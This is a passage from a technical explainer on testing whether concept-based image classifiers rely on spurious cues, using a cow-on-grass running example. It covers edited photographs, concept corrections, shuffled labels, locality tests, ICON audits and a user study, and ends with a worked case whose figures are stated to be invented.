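| 7. User study | Whether explanations improve people's decisions | People decide better with the concepts than with the label alone |

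Tests 3 to 5 are designed for models with a concept layer, but other classifiers can take modified versions.

### Photographs without the cue, or with the cue reversed

This test requires photographs of cows and other animals, both on grass and elsewhere, with accuracy measured separately for each of the four groups. If the accuracy for cows on beaches is near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 photographs and about 10 with 100. The test should not include any photographs used to choose λ or the layer. Delzer and Bender's results show how misleading a choice based on two validation images per group can be.

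Accuracy on images without the cue also matters, because a correction can reduce it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* used P-ClArC on a network that had learned to rely on timestamps. With an ordinary concept vector, accuracy improved slightly on images with a timestamp but dropped significantly on images without one, because the vector also represented other concepts.

A retrained model can pass the test by relying on another unwanted cue that is present in the test images. When Enouen and Galhotra removed unwanted concepts from a model and retrained it in the ordinary way, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", and both indicate an indoor scene. A cow classifier that now relies on open sky would do well on beaches but fail in barns, so the test should include several kinds of surroundings. The cows should also be similar in size and angle across these surroundings. Otherwise, cows on beaches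 may be harder to recognise simply because they are further away.

### Photographs edited to change one concept

Comparing two versions of one photograph avoids this problem if the edit changes only the intended concept. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, checks this automatically. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region that should change. The check then compares colours, edges and local structure in the two versions. An edit passes if these change enough inside the outline and very little outside it.

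Image editors often fall short of this. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that the word "old" can fail to age a face where "aged" succeeds, and that the reverse happens with a different accompanying prompt. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows that searching for any change that flips the classifier's answer can alter hair colour, gender and makeup at once if the classifier has learned them together. The paper's method changes one learned direction at a time.

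For the cow classifier, the team could replace the sand under a cow with grass and record the change in the cow score rather than the predicted label, because the score can drop a long way before the label changes. A second edit, from sand to gravel, would show how much the score changes because of the editing itself. A model that still relies on the background can pass this test if the edited grass lacks the feature the model uses, such as a particular shade of green. The team should therefore first confirm that the same edits strongly change the original classifier's score.

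### Correcting concept scores, singly and in groups

In a model with a concept layer, the team can replace predicted concept scores with true values and see whether accuracy improves. It should correct each concept alone, then correct larger and larger groups, adding concepts in several random orders. It should record accuracy after every step, because correcting some concepts can lower accuracy even when correcting all of them raises it.

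*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports that a Label-Free CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7 per cent to 77.8 per cent after 50 of its 143 concepts were set to their correct values. Part of the drop may come from how the concepts were corrected. The model's scores have no natural "present" or "absent" value, so Park set each corrected concept to the average score of the training images with the same "present" or "absent" label.

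A model that relies on its concepts can still gain little from a single correction, because an ordinary concept layer doesn't update related concepts. Correcting "white wing" leaves the score for "white belly" unchanged, even if the same misleading light made both wrong. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bird model needed 13 corrections per image to get from about 68 to 90 per cent accuracy.

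They add a small network that receives all the concept scores, including those a person has corrected, and predicts the uncorrected concepts again. To train it, they simulate a person who always corrects the most uncertain concept, and they penalise errors in the updated scores after each correction. The network can't overwrite the person's values. The rest of the model can stay frozen.

| Goal | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
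|---|---|---|
| Birds: a tenth of the original concept loss | 23 | 11 |
| Birds: 93.9% class accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals: a tenth of the original concept loss | more than 60 | about 16 |
| Animals: 98% class accuracy | 19 | 12 |

The gain was smaller for celebrity portraits, where eight concepts carried too little information. Even with all eight corrected, accuracy stayed below 38 per cent.

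Park's own model uses Bayes' rule to update the other concepts. It estimates the probability that an image belongs to each of several hidden profiles, which are typical combinations of concepts. Suppose two profiles are equally likely for a photograph of a cow on a beach. In the first profile, 80 per cent of animals have an udder and 90 per cent stand on grass. In the second, 10 per cent have an udder and 30 per cent stand on grass. When someone confirms that the cow has an udder, the first profile's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. The predicted probability of grass then rises from 0.6 to 0.83, further from the correct value of 0.

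On the bird photographs, which have no such misleading link, five corrections raised this model's accuracy to 96.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for a model that treats concepts as independent. But realignment learned from photographs of cows in meadows can bring back the link between cows and grass, so the team should first run the intervention test without realignment.

A bad model can still pass the correction test because corrections bypass the backbone. If the head uses "horns" sensibly but the backbone predicts "horns" from grass, every correction will help. The oracle-head test and separate concept accuracies for the four groups of photographs can reveal this problem.

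### Retraining with shuffled concept labels

Park also tests whether a model relies on the meaning of its concepts. Park keeps each training image's class but replaces its concept labels with the complete list from another image, chosen at random. The labels still occur together as often as before, but they no longer describe the images. Park then retrains the model with the same settings and measures its class accuracy. If the model can predict the class only through meaningful concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance.

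On CIFAR-100, Park's model and an ordinary model with hard scores both fell to chance accuracy, 1.0 per cent. A third model, which represents dependencies between concepts with a normal distribution, fell to 5.0 per cent. The Label-Free CBM scored 65.3 per cent, about the same as its 64.8 per cent with proper labels. With 892 soft scores, it could work much like the random mixtures of activations described earlier.

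The test exposes this kind of bypass well, but it evaluates a design and a training procedure rather than the particular model a team wants to use. It also can't detect when the model has learned a concept from the wrong cue. Suppose the "horns" unit responds to grass because horned cows usually stand on it. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between "horns" and grass, so accuracy falls to chance and the design passes.

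A classifier without a concept layer has no such labels to shuffle. For a similar control, the team can mix up the positive and negative images for "grass", compute a meaningless vector from them, and repeat the retraining with it. If accuracy on beaches improves as much as with the real vector, the improvement has little to do with grass.

### Whether a score depends on its own part of the image

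Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, test for the wrong cue directly. A concept's local region is the smallest part of the image that is enough to recognise it, and its score should not depend on anything else. They measure this in three ways:

- **Locality leakage** is the largest change in the score that an algorithm can cause by altering pixels outside the region.
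- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference in the score between real images that have the same label for the concept.
- **Locality masking** compares the change in the score after covering the concept's own region with the change after covering the region of an unrelated concept.

By the first measure, the scores were sensitive to changes outside the region even in simple pictures of triangles and squares, where the shape at one position revealed nothing about the others. All the networks predicted the concepts perfectly, but such changes could move the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. The algorithm can create patterns that no photograph contains, so the result shows that background changes can move a score, not that the score normally depends on the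 background.

Masking is more informative for a classifier of photographs. The table shows the average change in the score:

| Model and images | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept layer, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-Free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Probabilistic concept model, birds | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary concept layer, everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
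| Probabilistic concept model, everyday objects | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird model, covering the tail did not change the prediction for "tail colour". Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers this colour from the head or body. They suggest training on more varied combinations of concepts, which for the cow classifier means horned and hornless animals on every kind of ground. When a model had seen half of the available combinations, the second measure fell to 0.06 for the synthetic shapes and 0.14 for the photographs.

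The third row shows a bad model whose scores barely change when either the right region or an unrelated region is removed. It would pass a test that only removed unrelated regions. A model should therefore pass only if its scores change a lot when the right region is removed and barely change when an unrelated one is. Like training on masks, this test doesn't work for concepts without a region of their own.

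### Auditing many concepts at once

All these tests examine suspects that somebody has already named, and usually one at a time. *ICON decomposition* audits a whole list together, so that "outdoors" doesn't get credit for an effect of "grass" merely because the two often appear together. It needs a few hundred images with labels for every concept and for the class, and it works as follows for each layer:

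1. It searches for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible. If H contains the activations and C the labels, it chooses weights u and v of length 1 to maximise the covariance of Hu and Cv. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search, until a new pair adds less than 1 per cent.
2. It divides the variance that each pair explains among the original labels. The label with the largest weight comes first and gets everything it can explain alone. Each later label gets only what it adds.

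Suppose "grass" alone explains 60 per cent of the variation in one of these sums, "outdoors" alone explains 40 per cent, and both together explain 62 per cent. Counting "grass" first gives it a share of 60 and "outdoors" a share of 2, whereas counting "outdoors" first would give it 40 and "grass" 22. The data can't determine which division is right, and ICON favours the stronger concept to avoid false alarms. The shares of all the labels, plus an unexplained remainder, add up to 100 per cent of the layer's variance.

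The researchers first tested this on synthetic images with 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. They trained 90 networks and measured each concept's true effect by changing the concept in the program that generated the images. They then compared ICON with seven other methods, including TCAV, on an error scale from 0 to 1. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15.

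They then added a microscope lens to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer collection and trained a network on each version. Across these networks, ICON's score for the lens at the output, as a share of the total for all listed labels, rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. The more important check used the network that had never seen the lens. Even when the lens and melanoma had a correlation of up to 0.94 in the test images, ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent in the last two layers, whereas a linear classifier used to detect the lens in the activations gave it up to 12 per cent.

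In a third experiment, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. After the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. The drop supports ICON's attribution, although the new sample was also smaller, which could account for some of the loss.

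The way ICON avoids false cues can also make it overlook real ones. If 95 per cent of the cows in the audit photographs stand on grass, "cow" and "grass" are nearly the same label, and ICON may attribute the effect of grass to "cow". The audit therefore needs roughly equal numbers of photographs with both cows and grass, only cows, only grass, and neither. It also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, and it can't identify a cue that is missing from the list. A large unexplained share suggests either problem. The researchers recommend confirming the audit's findings with targeted tests, such as the edited photographs.

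### Whether the explanations help people

A model can pass every technical test and still not help its user. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 participants recruited online. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent; in the other, 342 told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model had six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items.

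Participants received one of four levels of support, with the following accuracy:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the detected concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support. Concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the label alone in either study, but they did help people resist some of the model's mistakes. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for those who saw only the label.

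People mostly changed concepts that had been wrongly detected. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the correct ones. But about a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows was 86 per cent, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence that changing concepts helps, because the people who did so may have been more motivated. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the whole improvement, since leaving out the inactive participants made no difference for emails.

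They conclude that concept models are most useful when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to see, and people actually interact with the model. The concepts were easy to see in the sparrow study because the team had chosen photographs that showed all six and checked the labels by hand. An explanation can also help people without describing what the model used, so its helpfulness does not prove that the model relies on the concepts.

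### The cow classifier after a grass penalty

Suppose a team has retrained its cow classifier with a penalty on sensitivity to "grass", keeping the backbone frozen. It has collected 100 new test photographs for each combination of animal and ground. **All figures in this example are invented.**

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the sensitivity to the "grass" vector | 2.2 | 0.1 |
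| TCAV score for "grass" | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy: cows in meadows | 97% | 96% |
| Accuracy: cows on beaches | 41% | 43% |
| Accuracy: other animals in meadows | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy: other animals on beaches | 96% | 96% |
| Change in cow score: sand to grass | +3.1 | +2.9 |
| Change in cow score: sand to gravel | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Change in cow score: sand to green sand | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| Change in cow score: sand to sand-coloured grass | +1.7 | +0.2 |
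| Change in cow score: grey patch over the head | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Change in cow score: equal patch over grassy ground | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| ICON share at the output: grass texture | 14% | 2% |
| ICON share at the output: green ground | 18% | 29% |

The classifier fails the first test, although the first two rows look like a success. On the beach photographs, seven answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. Retraining with a meaningless vector gives 42 per cent, so using the real vector made almost no difference by comparison.

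The edits show that this happens because the classifier now ignores the texture of grass but reacts almost twice as strongly to its colour. The "grass" vector evidently represented the texture of the blades but not their green colour, so the penalty made the classifier rely on colour instead of texture. The joint audit shows the same shift, but only because the team had listed texture and colour separately. As a substitute for interventions on concept scores, the team also removes the "grass" component from the activations, and the cow score hardly changes. This isn't independent evidence that the classifier has stopped relying on grass, because this removal uses the same vector as the penalty.

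Raising λ would not help, since the sensitivity to this vector is already close to zero. The team should replace the vector with the average change in activations when sand becomes grass under the same cow, as in the earlier alignment test. That change includes both texture and colour. Alternatively, the team can penalise separate vectors for texture and colour. If accuracy on meadow cows then falls, the chosen layer probably mixes green with features that the task needs, and the team could try an earlier layer or train on edited photographs that show each cow on several kinds of ground.

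The patch over the head also shows that the classifier hardly uses the head, so without grass it may rely on fences or sky instead. The next tests should therefore include cows in barns and on snow. They should also include new beach photographs, because the team has already used the first hundred to guide the repair. If changing sand to grass no longer affects the prediction but accuracy on beaches is still low, grass was not the only problem. The classifier may be treating the sea as evidence for another animal, which the team can check by replacing the sea with plain grey.
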